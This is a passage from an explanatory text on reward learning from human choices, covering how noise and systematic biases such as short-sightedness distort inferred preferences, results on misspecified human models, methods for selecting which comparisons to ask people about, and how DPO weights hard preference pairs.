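A developer could change how easy chatbot responses are to judge, for example by giving annotators more time or pointing out factual claims to check. If people have no leaning, two equally good responses will split the vote evenly at every β, so if the split becomes lopsided with help, the responses were not equally good. The help has to be neutral, because a note that points out only one response's faults would create a new leaning.

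## How far systematic biases distort inferred values

Most of the errors considered so far were random. People also make systematic errors, such as giving too little weight to the future or overestimating their chances, and collecting more data doesn't average these out.

Suppose the tenant already lives in the nearer flat and would have to spend 600 euros to move. The tenant would still pay 200 euros a month to avoid the extra commute. The tenant would stay in the farther flat for a year, but thinks only three months ahead. If rent at the farther flat is 400 euros a month lower, the tenant counts a net gain of 200 euros in each of the three months, which just covers the move, so the two options are tied. An analyst who assumes that the tenant considers the whole year would infer a net gain of only 50 euros a month, and would conclude that the tenant would pay 350 euros a month to avoid the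 commute.

Changing β would not correct this, because β doesn't affect where the tie occurs. A noisy-rational model with a commute price of 350 euros and a quarter of the true β would fit the tenant's answers at every rent. The analyst could expose the mistake by offering to pay for the move, since the tie would then occur at 200 euros instead of 350.

Reward-learning researchers study such errors mainly in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the reward a person is pursuing from how they act over time. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of a robot that learns to cross a city from an expert's routes. A robot that only copies the expert's turns can fail at junctions the expert never visited, while one that has inferred what the expert values can plan a new route. Econometricians have a parallel literature on *dynamic discrete choice*, and *Dynamic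 Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects the two fields. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) points out that even if we know exactly how a person acts, several rewards fit that behaviour, whatever model of the person we assume.

A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation. Under Boltzmann rationality, the probability of action a in situation s is proportional to e^(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect from taking a in s and acting well afterwards. A choice is near-indifferent if two actions have almost equal values of Q.

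### Biases that make behaviour more informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied biases in simulated people, because researchers can't choose a real person's biases or check an inferred reward against the true one. A perfectly rational person values a situation according to the *Bellman equation*:

V(s) = maxₐ E[r + γV(s′)].

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, E is the average over what might happen, and the *discount factor* γ sets how much the future counts. Chan and colleagues altered one part of the equation at a time:

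| Part of the equation | Resulting bias |
|---|---|
| Choosing the best action | Boltzmann noise |
| The probabilities of what happens next | Illusion of control, optimism or pessimism |
| The size of each reward | Prospect bias, in which large gains and losses feel smaller than they are and losses can count for more |
| Adding present and future reward | Extremal bias, in which the best moment counts instead of the total |
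| The weight on the future | Short-sightedness (myopia) or hyperbolic discounting |

The simulations tested each bias in 20 random environments, with 64 possible rewards in each. An analyst who knew the bias watched up to 30 steps of behavior and used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each reward. Extreme biases often made the inference worse. But every type of bias except prospect bias had at least one setting at which the analyst inferred the reward better than from a perfectly rational person's behavior.

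A short-sighted person's choices can reveal more about their preferences than a rational person's. In one example, a walker on a slippery frozen lake can take a long detour around a hole to a large reward, or go to a small reward nearby. A rational walker takes the detour whether the small reward is worth 1 or 0, so the route reveals nothing about the small reward's value. A short-sighted walker who plans five steps ahead goes to the small reward if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0, so the route reveals its value.

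Behaviour is informative about a reward if a different reward would have changed the behaviour. Chan and colleagues prove an extreme version of the earlier result that noise can help. In the case they consider, a rational person's choices reveal nothing about the size of a reward, while the choices of a Boltzmann-rational person with a known β would reveal it exactly, given unlimited data.

Chan and colleagues also simulated a driver merging into a lane between two slower cars. The driver gave one of four possible weights to keeping up speed, and the analyst had to infer which. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the analyst learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead merged if the weight was low, but left the road to overtake if it was high. Watching this driver gave the analyst about as much information as narrowing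 the four possibilities down to two. A second method, which estimated all the reward weights, also did better with short-sighted drivers, but its search started from the true weights, which an analyst wouldn't know.

These gains depend on knowing the bias. When the analyst assumed Boltzmann rationality with β fixed at 10, the inferred rewards could be less accurate than the analyst's initial guess before observing any behaviour. The loss of accuracy from this mistake was far larger than any difference in accuracy between one bias and another.

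A walker who looks at most four steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because the other reward is more than four steps away. A Boltzmann-rational walker would go there only if the nearby reward were worth almost as much as the distant one, so an analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that it is. An analyst who knew how far the walker looked would conclude only that the nearby reward was worth having.

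Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength often still gave much better results than assuming Boltzmann rationality. Mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness altogether. Part of the harm from assuming Boltzmann rationality may have come from fixing β at 10, since a high β makes every biased step count as strong evidence of what the person values.

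The Boltzmann model also treats errors at each step as independent, although a walker who overlooks one distant reward will probably overlook the next. In 2022, Cassidy Laidlaw and Anca Dragan proposed the *Boltzmann policy distribution*, which assigns probabilities to whole policies instead of single actions. It makes better policies exponentially more likely and assumes that each person keeps to one policy, so an early mistake helps predict later ones. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) objects that such work assumes the policy never changes, and studies how to infer preferences from someone who is still learning.

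### From a wrong model to a wrong reward

No model of people will be perfect, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging theorem and one encouraging one. They measure the model's error by its *KL divergence* from the person's real policy. To calculate this, they divide each action's true probability by the probability the model gives it, take the logarithm, and average the result over the actions the person takes.

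One discouraging theorem is that an arbitrarily small error in the model of human behaviour can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. Suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1, where high numbers are better if the reward parameter θ is near 1 and low numbers are better if it is near 0. If the person picks 1, the analyst infers that θ is near 1. But a person whose θ is near 0 might also pick 1 because of an odd fixation on a tiny interval of numbers close to it. The interval can be so narrow that the model is almost exactly right about the person's behaviour overall, yet the analyst is wrong about θ by nearly its whole range.

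For any dataset, the proof constructs a person with such fixations on exactly the actions that the analyst happened to observe. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice. The proof also requires a continuous range of actions, so it doesn't apply to a tenant who can only say yes or no.

The encouraging theorem assumes that both the true policy and the model are *strongly log-concave*. This means that if we plot the log-likelihood of any action against the reward parameters, the curve bends downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least c. In that case,

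average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average model error.

Halving the model error therefore halves the limit on the squared reward error. The log-concavity assumption rules out actions that become less likely as a reward rises and then more likely again, but such actions can occur even in simple situations. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is best if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. They also assume that the correct model would recover the true reward, which sets aside the problem of several rewards fitting the same behaviour.

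Hong and colleagues don't discuss how c depends on the difficulty of a choice, but we can infer it from the formula. In the two-option logistic model, the curvature in m is the Fisher information of one answer, β²p(1 − p). The constant c can't exceed the smallest curvature among the choices and values of m under consideration, so confident choices make it small. For our tenant, the curvature at 400 euros is a fourteenth of that at 200, so the same model error permits a squared error in m at least 14 times as large. If m could be any number, c would be zero and the theorem would not limit the error in m.

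The bound is only an upper limit, but the actual errors follow the same pattern. For the earlier landlord who assumed a β of 0.01 instead of 0.02, the two errors compare as follows:

| Offer (euros) | Model error (KL divergence) | Error in the inferred balance point (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 250 | 0.026 | 50 |
| 300 | 0.067 | 100 |
| 400 | 0.073 | 200 |
| 600 | 0.016 | 400 |

Between 300 and 600 euros, the model error falls by three-quarters while the error in the balance point quadruples. A model can therefore predict confident choices very well and still give badly wrong values.

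Hong and colleagues also derive upper limits on the model error itself when a person is short-sighted or has false beliefs about what actions do. Both limits grow in proportion to the size of the bias, but they are very loose. In one of their experiments, the person has five possible actions, the goal is worth 3 and the discount factor is 0.98. If the person's own discount factor were 0.97, the formula would only guarantee that the model error is at most 500, whereas a model that assumed completely random moves would be off by at most 1.6.

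Their experiments are more reassuring than these limits. In three simulated grids, a person could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or take a dangerous route to the goal. Short-sighted people preferred the waypoint, while people who underestimated how often they would slip preferred the goal. In every grid, small errors in the model of the person were associated with small errors in the inferred reward. The same was true in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The analyst had to infer the pad's location from the actions of simulated players who misjudged the power of their engines or hadn't finished learning the game.

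Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing a simplified version. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them and blended it into a near-optimal model of the player. As the imitation policy's share of the blend grew, the inferred position of the pad became more accurate. But the blending was designed to end at the correct model, and a psychologist improving a model of people has no guarantee of reaching one. The experiment also had only one unknown, the position of the pad.

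### Mistakes that leave the reward usable

An inferred reward can be wrong in size and still be useful, if acting on it leads to the right behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use two standards. The weaker one requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true one, and the stronger one requires it to rank all policies in the same order. They then work out which mistakes about the person each model can tolerate, given unlimited data:

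| Model the analyst assumes | Mistakes that preserve the best policies | Mistakes that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the best actions in each situation are still the most common | A wrong β only |

An analyst who assumes perfect optimality takes the observed actions to be the best ones. If the person takes a worse action, the analyst infers a reward under which that action is best, so any departure from the model changes the conclusion about what to do. The Boltzmann model also uses how often people take each action, which is more information than an analyst needs to identify the best one. A mistake can distort these frequencies, and therefore the inferred differences in value, without changing which action is the most common. For example, the tenant who picks the better flat only 60% of the time still picks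 it most often.

This tolerance doesn't extend to the short-sighted walker, whose most common action isn't the best one. It is consistent with Xing's example of a reversed ranking, because Skalse and Abate assume that some reward fits the behaviour exactly, and in Xing's example no utilities fitted all the choices.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that under all the standard models, even a small mistake about the discount factor or about what actions lead to can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank all policies identically, to 1. No standard model can guarantee an error below 0.5, however small the mistake in the discount factor.

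They explain this with the example of a person who can travel to a destination directly or via a stopover. Suppose the analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.95. Adding 950 euros for reaching the stopover and subtracting 1,000 for the next step would not change the person's predicted behaviour, so the analyst can't tell whether the true reward includes these payments. If the person's real discount factor is 0.90, the payments are together worth 50 euros. Multiplying both by 1,000 gives a reward that fits the behaviour just as well under the assumed factor but, under the real one, recommends the stopover almost regardless of its drawbacks.

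Skalse and Abate also consider people whose behaviour differs slightly from the model in any way, and again find that no continuous model can guarantee a small error. Their proof uses people to whom almost nothing matters. Such a person acts nearly at random, as would someone with exactly the opposite reward, so a tiny change in behaviour can make one look like the other. A slightly wrong model can therefore reverse the inferred direction of a preference when the person is nearly indifferent, and greatly change its inferred size when they choose confidently.

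These are worst cases, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that people are unlikely to care about almost nothing. Hong and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the behaviour fits only one reward and that the log-likelihood is sufficiently curved, so they reach more optimistic conclusions about short-sightedness. An analyst with good reason to expect a simple reward could likewise rule out huge positive and negative rewards that almost cancel. But a general-purpose prior distribution may not be a neutral way to do this. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* finds that the most popular prior is biased towards some policies.

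Observing people in several environments can also help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that, if actions have sufficiently different effects across the environments, the inferred reward will work in new ones even if some ambiguity remains. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee to people who choose imperfectly. If a single reward close to the true one explains a person's behaviour in every environment, the learned reward will do about as well in a new environment as the person would. The guarantee covers a wrong β, because that error only multiplies all rewards by a constant. It probably doesn't cover most short-sighted people, because the reward that would explain a short-sighted walker's route changes with the map.

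### Fitting β to each kind of feedback

Modelling every bias is difficult, so an analyst might keep the Boltzmann model and choose β more carefully. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, estimated a separate β for each of three kinds of feedback: demonstrating a route, comparing two routes, and stopping a robot partway along one. They gave people a known reward to pursue, found the β that best explained each kind of feedback, and then used that β to infer an unknown reward.

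With simulated Boltzmann-rational people, this worked about as well as knowing the true β. The usual default of β = 1 did much worse when people were noisier than it implies, but assuming too low a β did little harm, much as in the tests of depth perception. Ghosal and colleagues show how strongly a high β makes an analyst overreact to a mistake. If a person picks an option worse than the best available one by L, the likelihood of the true reward is at most e^(−βL). If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones at any β.

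Ghosal and colleagues used only five pieces of feedback and measured how much reward a robot would lose by acting on what it had learned, so overreacting to a mistake mattered more than misjudging the size of a preference.

Fitting β also helped with some systematic biases. It improved inference from demonstrations by people who were short-sighted or focused on the best moment, but not by optimists. One reason is that the best-fitting β for short-sighted people was similar across rewards, so it carried over to new ones, while for optimists it varied more. Even a β that carries over and fits well may not reveal what people value, because at a discount factor of 0.1 the Boltzmann model could closely reproduce their behaviour with almost any reward. A correct model of the bias often gave much better results than a fitted β.

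β also affects which kind of feedback is most useful. A demonstration is a choice among all possible routes, so it can reveal more than a comparison if the person chooses carefully (high β). A noisy person (low β) will often demonstrate a route that reveals little about the reward, whereas a comparison can present two routes that differ in a useful way. In the simulations, demonstrations were more informative at high β and comparisons at low β.

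Ghosal and colleagues tested the method on seven people, who gave demonstrations using deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β improved inference from these demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request. The study was very small. Calibration also requires people to act on a reward that someone else has given them, which is easy to arrange when the reward depends on coloured squares on a grid, but harder when it depends on something people already have feelings about.

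### Options the person never considered

A model can also be wrong about what a person was choosing between. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) give the example of a shop that sells two packets of peanuts. A shopper notices only the expensive one, because of its flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packets infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

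Freedman and colleagues simulated many such mistakes in four grids, and the typical mistake didn't change what the robot went on to do. They also proved that the average loss is zero if the person would pick the same option from either set and the robot is equally likely to mistake either set for the other. Each harmful mistake is then offset by an equally likely reverse mistake that helps.

The worst losses occurred when the person had overlooked the best option and the person's and robot's sets each contained options that the other lacked. But a single overlooked option can do serious damage. In another experiment, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and the best of these was long and crossed lava. The robot also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. It treated the person as having rejected that route, inferred a badly wrong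 reward, and acted much worse than if it had known which routes the person had considered.

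## Which comparisons to ask people about

An analyst who asks people questions, instead of watching what they do, knows which options they compared and can choose comparisons that are likely to reveal a lot. The earlier calculations showed which offers are most informative if the landlord already knows roughly where the tenant's balance point is, but at the start the landlord doesn't know this.

The landlord may be unable to predict the tenant's answer because the landlord doesn't know what the tenant prefers, or because the tenant is torn. An answer is useful only as far as it reduces the landlord's ignorance. *Beyond Labels* (2026) gives the example of asking people to label a neutral word such as "table". Their answers are hard to predict mostly because of noise, so there is little to learn from them.

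*Mutual information* separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, use it to choose what a robot should ask:

information = H(answer) − E[H(answer | preferences)].

H is entropy, measured in bits. The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is to the learner. The second measures how unpredictable it would still be to someone who knew the person's true preferences, averaged over all the preferences the learner considers possible.

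Suppose the landlord thinks the tenant's balance point is either 100 or 300 euros, with equal probability, and knows that β is 0.02. Three possible offers compare as follows:

| Offer (euros) | Chance of a yes if m = 100 | Chance of a yes if m = 300 | Entropy for the landlord | Average entropy if m were known | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 88% | 12% | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
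| 300 | 98% | 50% | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| 400 | 99.8% | 88% | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

The best offer is 200 euros. The landlord can't predict the answer at all, but the tenant finds the question fairly easy, because the true balance point is 100 euros away in either case. An ideal question would provide one full bit of information, because the landlord would consider both answers equally likely and the tenant would be certain which to give. A choice between two identical flats would be just as unpredictable to the landlord, but it would provide no information because the tenant would choose at random.

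### When near-ties become the best questions

Suppose later answers narrow the balance point to either 190 or 210 euros. An offer of 200 is still the best question, but it is now a near-tie for the tenant as well, so the answer provides only 0.007 bits of information.

We can derive the general rule for a learner who is nearly right. Let v be the variance of the landlord's belief about m. If v is small, the landlord's uncertainty about the probability of a yes has a variance of about (βp(1 − p))²v, because the S-shaped curve has a slope of βp(1 − p). The entropy of a yes-or-no answer, as a function of p, has a curvature of −1/(p(1 − p)). Averaging over the landlord's uncertainty therefore gives

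information ≈ ½vβ²p(1 − p),

in natural units, which we divide by 0.69 to get bits. This is half of v times the Fisher information. Since v is the same for every offer, mutual information now ranks the offers just as Fisher information does.

When options differ in several ways, the learner may be much less sure about some gaps than others, so an expected tie isn't always the best question. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), which describes a system for learning which vibrations a person likes, gives a formula for how much information an answer provides when the belief about the gap is normally distributed. With normal noise that has a standard deviation of 85 euros, as in the earlier example, an answer provides 0.006 bits if the landlord expects a tie and is sure of this to within about 10 euros. If the landlord expects a gap of 100 euros with a standard deviation of 200, it provides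 about 0.54 bits.

### Questions that people can answer

Bıyık and colleagues developed their method as an alternative to *volume removal*, which picks the question that should rule out the most candidate preferences. Suppose a robot is learning how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely. Using volume removal, the robot would ask the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. A reliable answer would halve the range, but the person can't tell the two speeds apart.

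An even worse flaw is that the method's scoring rule always gives the maximum score to a question with two identical options. To score a two-option question, the rule averages each answer's probability over the candidate preferences, squares the two averages, and subtracts their sum from one. The score can't exceed one half, which is what identical options get. Bıyık and colleagues conclude that volume removal works in practice only because the search for the best question usually stops before finding this useless one.

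In simulations of four robot tasks, with 100 simulated people, choosing questions by mutual information led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal. The researchers then tested both methods on real people, 15 with simulated tasks and 12 with a robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method. People rated the mutual-information questions as easier in every task. In the two tasks where the researchers asked about the robot's learned behaviour, people also preferred the behaviour it had learned from those questions.

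These results show that ignoring the person's hesitation hurts learning. They are weaker evidence that mutual information selects unusually easy questions, because simulated people gave only slightly fewer wrong answers to its questions than to random ones. Compared with volume removal, mutual information reduced wrong answers most early on, as we would expect if the options in its questions become more evenly matched as the learner improves.

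Mutual information is hard to calculate for a neural network with many parameters. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) calls mutual information the state of the art for simpler rewards, but says the most common method for neural networks is to train several and ask about the pair on which their predictions disagree most. This method at least targets what the learner doesn't know, since the networks don't disagree about a pair if they all predict an even split.

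### Balanced surveys and their critics

Market researchers had recommended near-ties long before. In *conjoint analysis*, they ask people about whole products and use the answers to estimate how much people value each feature. Designers of choice surveys used to plan them as if no feature affected people's choices. Huber and Zwerina (1996), in *The importance of utility balance in efficient choice designs*, showed that reasonable guesses about how much people value each feature lead to more efficient surveys, because the designer can then offer options that people are about equally likely to choose, a property called *utility balance*.

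Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, found that a popular program for choosing questions biases its estimates of people's preferences. The program asks people to rate how much they prefer one product to another, and uses their earlier answers to pick pairs with nearly equal estimated utilities. But a pair may look balanced because errors in those answers hid a real difference, so the true gap tends to be wider than the estimate. When the program corrects for the unexpectedly wide gaps, it raises its estimates of the weights on product features too far, and raises small weights proportionally more than large ones.

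In a simulation with 1,000 people and ten features of a laptop bag, the program overestimated the smallest weight by 18% and the largest by 12%. Because it also overestimated the weight on price, it put people's willingness to pay for the most valuable feature at $142 instead of $150. A manufacturer who could add this feature for $145 would wrongly leave it out. In a real survey, the balanced questions produced response errors at least as large as those from a fixed set of questions.

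Hauser and Toubia say that asking people to choose rather than rate can reduce the bias, so their criticism applies less to reward models trained on comparisons. But we still learn almost nothing from a balanced choice if the options hardly differ.

### Spreading questions across features

*D-optimal design* considers both how close the choice is and how much the options differ. The analyst adds up the information matrices, p(1 − p)zz′, for each set of comparisons and picks the set whose sum has the largest determinant, as in the earlier choice of offers for estimating m and β together. If the weight on sunlight were also unknown, asking twice about the same trade-off between rent and commuting would leave the determinant at zero. The method therefore spreads questions across different trade-offs.

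Shen and colleagues included two versions of D-optimal design in the experiment described earlier. Both versions used the features in the last layer of a reward model and estimated p from that model. One also counted the information from earlier labels. Both gave better and more stable results than the six other methods, and retraining after every small batch of labels helped further.

All eight methods generally did better when they could pair responses to different prompts, and the method that picks pairs with the closest predicted rewards improved most. A likely reason is that two responses to the same prompt with nearly equal rewards are often similar in other ways. Responses to different prompts can be equally good but have very different features, so a near-tie between them reveals more.

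An analyst can also choose whom to ask, and Liu and colleagues describe methods that select the comparison and the annotator together. An annotator with a high β has the greatest advantage over one with a low β when the two options are exactly tied. The advantage shrinks as the gap between the options widens, because the high-β annotator's answers become predictable sooner.

### Getting every direction right

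D-optimal design reduces uncertainty about the weights, whether or not that uncertainty affects which option in a pair is better. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, instead aim to identify the better response in every pair with as few labels as possible. Their ideal allocation of questions solves

min over λ of max over z of √(z′H(λ)⁻¹z) / |w·z|, where H(λ) = Σ λ(z)p(1 − p)zz′.

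The terms mean the following:

- λ(z) is the share of questions that the analyst spends on the pair with feature differences z.
- H(λ) is the average Fisher information per question under that allocation.
- √(z′H(λ)⁻¹z) is the uncertainty about the utility gap for a pair. Dividing it by the square root of the number of answers gives the standard error.
- |w·z| is the size of the true gap in log odds, or the pair's distance from a tie.

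The ratio is large when the uncertainty is large compared with the gap. The pair with the largest ratio is the one whose direction is hardest to establish, and the analyst chooses the shares that make this largest ratio as small as possible. Suppose one pair has a gap of 2 with a standard error of 0.5, and another has a gap of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.3. A method based only on standard errors would focus on the first pair, although its direction is already clear. Zhao and Jun's method would focus on the second pair, because its ratio is 1.5 and the first pair's is 0.25. It might reduce the uncertainty about the second pair by asking about other pairs with the same features.

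The analyst doesn't know w, so Zhao and Jun estimate it in rounds and stop trying to settle a pair once its direction is clear. At the end, their algorithm asks all the selected questions again and uses only the new answers for the final estimate. Their guarantee doesn't cover the earlier answers, because those influenced which questions were asked next. The same dependence caused the bias Hauser and Toubia found.

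They also propose a simpler rule, which is to ask about the pair with the largest value of

width of the confidence interval on either side of the estimate − |estimated gap|.

If the width is twice the standard error, this is −1 for the first pair above and 0.4 for the near-tie. Zhao and Jun compare the rule with one that always asks about the most uncertain pair. Their example has d unrelated pairs, one with a small gap ε and the rest with a gap of 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their rule needs d + 1/ε² answers, while always asking about the most uncertain pair needs d/ε². With 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, that is 200 answers compared with 10,000.

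The method can waste effort on finding the direction of gaps too small to matter. When an offer was 10 euros from the balance point, the landlord needed about 270 answers to tell which side it was on. At one euro away it would take about 27,000, and few landlords would care about one euro.

Zhao and Jun tested the simple rule on Anthropic HH, a dataset of human comparisons of chatbot responses, by training a linear reward model on features from a small language model. Over 50 runs, the rule led to more accurate predictions of people's choices than five alternatives, including random selection and D-optimal design. Choosing the pairs closest to an estimated tie worked poorly at first but eventually caught up, which fits the earlier result that near-ties are best once the learner is nearly right. D-optimal design did well at first and then improved more slowly.

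The researchers also used each reward model to pick the best of eight responses to 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models gave higher average scores to the responses picked with Zhao and Jun's rule than to those picked with any alternative. The advantage over D-optimal design was relatively small, and some confidence intervals included zero.

In one simulation, 40 of 100 pairs were near-ties, and these differed from one another mainly along a single direction. Always asking about the closest pair gave the learner little information about the other directions, and this method did significantly worse than every other, including random selection.

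### Choosing pairs for the final model

A reward model is usually a means to a better language model, so the errors that matter most are those that change what the language model writes. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, study this for *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They prove upper and lower limits on how far the trained model falls short of the best one. With n comparisons, both limits are proportional to

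(1/n) × trace(IΣ⁻¹).

Here Σ measures how much the chosen pairs differ along each direction in the model's parameters, so Σ⁻¹ is large in directions where the comparisons give little information. The matrix I measures how strongly an error in each direction would change the probabilities of the model's responses. The trace adds up the errors, weighted by their effect. An analyst who minimises the trace asks few questions about directions that hardly affect the model's output.

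This formula doesn't include p(1 − p). The proofs assume that rewards are bounded, which limits how lopsided a choice can be, and absorb the remaining variation in p(1 − p) into constants. The criterion therefore doesn't favor near-ties. Its other practical advantage is that the analyst can calculate it from the original language model before collecting any labels.

In simulations, this approximation did almost as well as a design based on the true optimum, and better than random pairs. Pairing the responses that the original model was most likely to give did poorly. Han and colleagues then trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, using 175 comparisons selected from 1,000. This gave a better trade-off between positive sentiment and closeness to the original model than using the first 175 comparisons. They also trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on 50% or 60% of the 160,800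 comparisons in Anthropic HH. GPT-4.1 chose this model's responses over the dataset's preferred responses more often when the researchers selected the comparisons by their criterion than when they took an arbitrary subset.

The experiments with language models support selecting pairs over taking whichever pairs come first. They don't show that this criterion is better than D-optimal design or mutual information, because the researchers didn't compare it with those methods.

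### How much selection helps in practice

In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) paired a promising response with either another strong one or one that made the outcome especially uncertain. With 1,400 labels, an even mix of the two approaches produced a reward model with 59.7% accuracy, compared with 56.1% for random pairs. With 3,500 labels, comparing strong responses with each other did best, with 63.5% accuracy compared with 54.9% for random pairs.

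The researchers suggest that exploring uncertain responses becomes less useful as the model improves. That is plausible, but the second result comes from a single run, in which random selection did worse than it had with fewer labels. With 1,400 labels, the different mixes were too close to rank reliably. The language model had only 70 million parameters, and another AI model supplied the labels.

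Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found little benefit from selecting which pairs of responses to compare. They trained language models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, in which the model keeps generating new responses for comparison. Selected pairs improved the model's win rate against its original version no more than random pairs did, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long as a round with random pairs. The main exception was Gemma-2B, a small model. Its scores on general benchmarks sometimes collapsed when it trained on random pairs, and selection largely prevented this.

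This is evidence against one method, not against asking people about near-ties. Oh and colleagues selected prompts to which the model gave unpredictable responses, then chose the pairs of responses with the widest estimated reward gaps. The Fisher information formula implies that those pairs should reveal little about the size of a preference unless the estimates are badly wrong. Another AI model supplied the labels in this experiment, and the extra computing time would also matter less if each label required a paid expert.

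### What hard questions cost people

All these methods assume that the person's β doesn't depend on which questions the analyst selects. *Designing Discrete Choice Experiments* tested this in 44 surveys that varied the number of features and the differences between the options. People answered less consistently as the surveys became more efficient in theory, however many features there were. Differences in taste didn't explain the result.

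People may also change how they choose. Flynn, Bilger and colleagues (2016), in *Are Efficient Designs Used in Discrete Choice Experiments Too Difficult*, gave the same people two surveys about end-of-life care, one more efficient than the other. Most people didn't trade one feature off against another in the more efficient survey, but a third of those people did in the less efficient one. An analyst who treated their answers to the more efficient survey as noisy trade-offs would infer the wrong weights, however many people answered.

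If the only problem is a lower β, we can calculate when an easier question becomes better. A tie provides β²/4 of information about m. If β falls to b for ties but stays the same for an easier question, the easier question wins when

b/β < 2√(p(1 − p)).

For our tenant, the necessary fall in β is as follows. The last column counts information per second, using the decision times from the drift-diffusion model and assuming that a tie still takes four seconds:

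| Easier offer (euros) | Information compared with a tie at the same β | Fall in β at a tie that makes the easier offer better | The same, per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 79% | 11% | 8% |
| 300 | 42% | 35% | 26% |
| 350 | 18% | 57% | 45% |
| 400 | 7% | 73% | 62% |

If people answer near-ties a little less carefully, a slightly easier question becomes better, but they would have to become much noisier before an obvious question was worth asking. These figures assume that the landlord knows β for each kind of question. If the landlord doesn't, near-ties still have one advantage, because a wrong β doesn't bias the estimate when answers split evenly.

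Fatigue can build up over a survey. Suppose the tenant's β falls steadily from 0.02 to 0.01 over 100 ties, but stays at 0.02 if all the offers are 250 euros. The ties would then provide 58% of the information they would have provided without fatigue, and the 250-euro offers would provide 79% of that amount. But close choices don't always make people noisier. In Swait and Adamowicz's data, the most evenly matched choices were never the noisiest.

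A learner that assumes the same β everywhere will mistake pairs that are hard to compare for near-ties, and may keep asking about them even though each answer reveals very little. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) instead gives each feature its own β, which can change from one question to the next. The robot can then direct the person's attention to the features it most needs to learn about.

Bıyık and colleagues account for the burden on people by subtracting a penalty from each question's mutual information. The penalty can reflect how long the question takes or how hard it is to understand. They prove that the robot should stop asking when even the best remaining question has a penalty larger than its mutual information. If the landlord sets the penalty at 0.01 bits per question, the first question in the earlier example is well worth asking, because it provides 0.47 bits. Once the balance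 point is known to be either 190 or 210 euros, the best offer provides only 0.007 bits, so the landlord should stop.

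## Whether hard comparisons help or harm language-model training

Developers often start with comparisons that are already labelled, so they choose which to keep rather than which to have labelled. Researchers disagree about whether to keep the hard comparisons. Most of the evidence comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO).

DPO gives every response an *implicit reward*. This is the logarithm of the response's probability under the model in training, minus the logarithm of its probability under the original model, multiplied by a constant. (Papers call the constant β, but it sets the penalty for departing from the original model and isn't a person's rationality parameter.) Let g be the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. For each pair, DPO minimises the loss −log σ(g), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with implicit rewards in place of utilities.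 The slope of the loss gives each pair a weight of σ(−g), the probability that the model currently assigns to the answer the annotator didn't give:

| Gap (g) | Probability the model gives the recorded choice | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| −4 | 2% | 4.02 | 0.98 |

Pairs that the model gets wrong have the most influence on training. Fisher information ranks pairs differently because it averages over both possible labels before either has been given. Once a pair is labeled, it can be "hard" because the model scores the two responses almost equally or because the label contradicts the model's confident prediction.

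### Dropping hard pairs and keeping them

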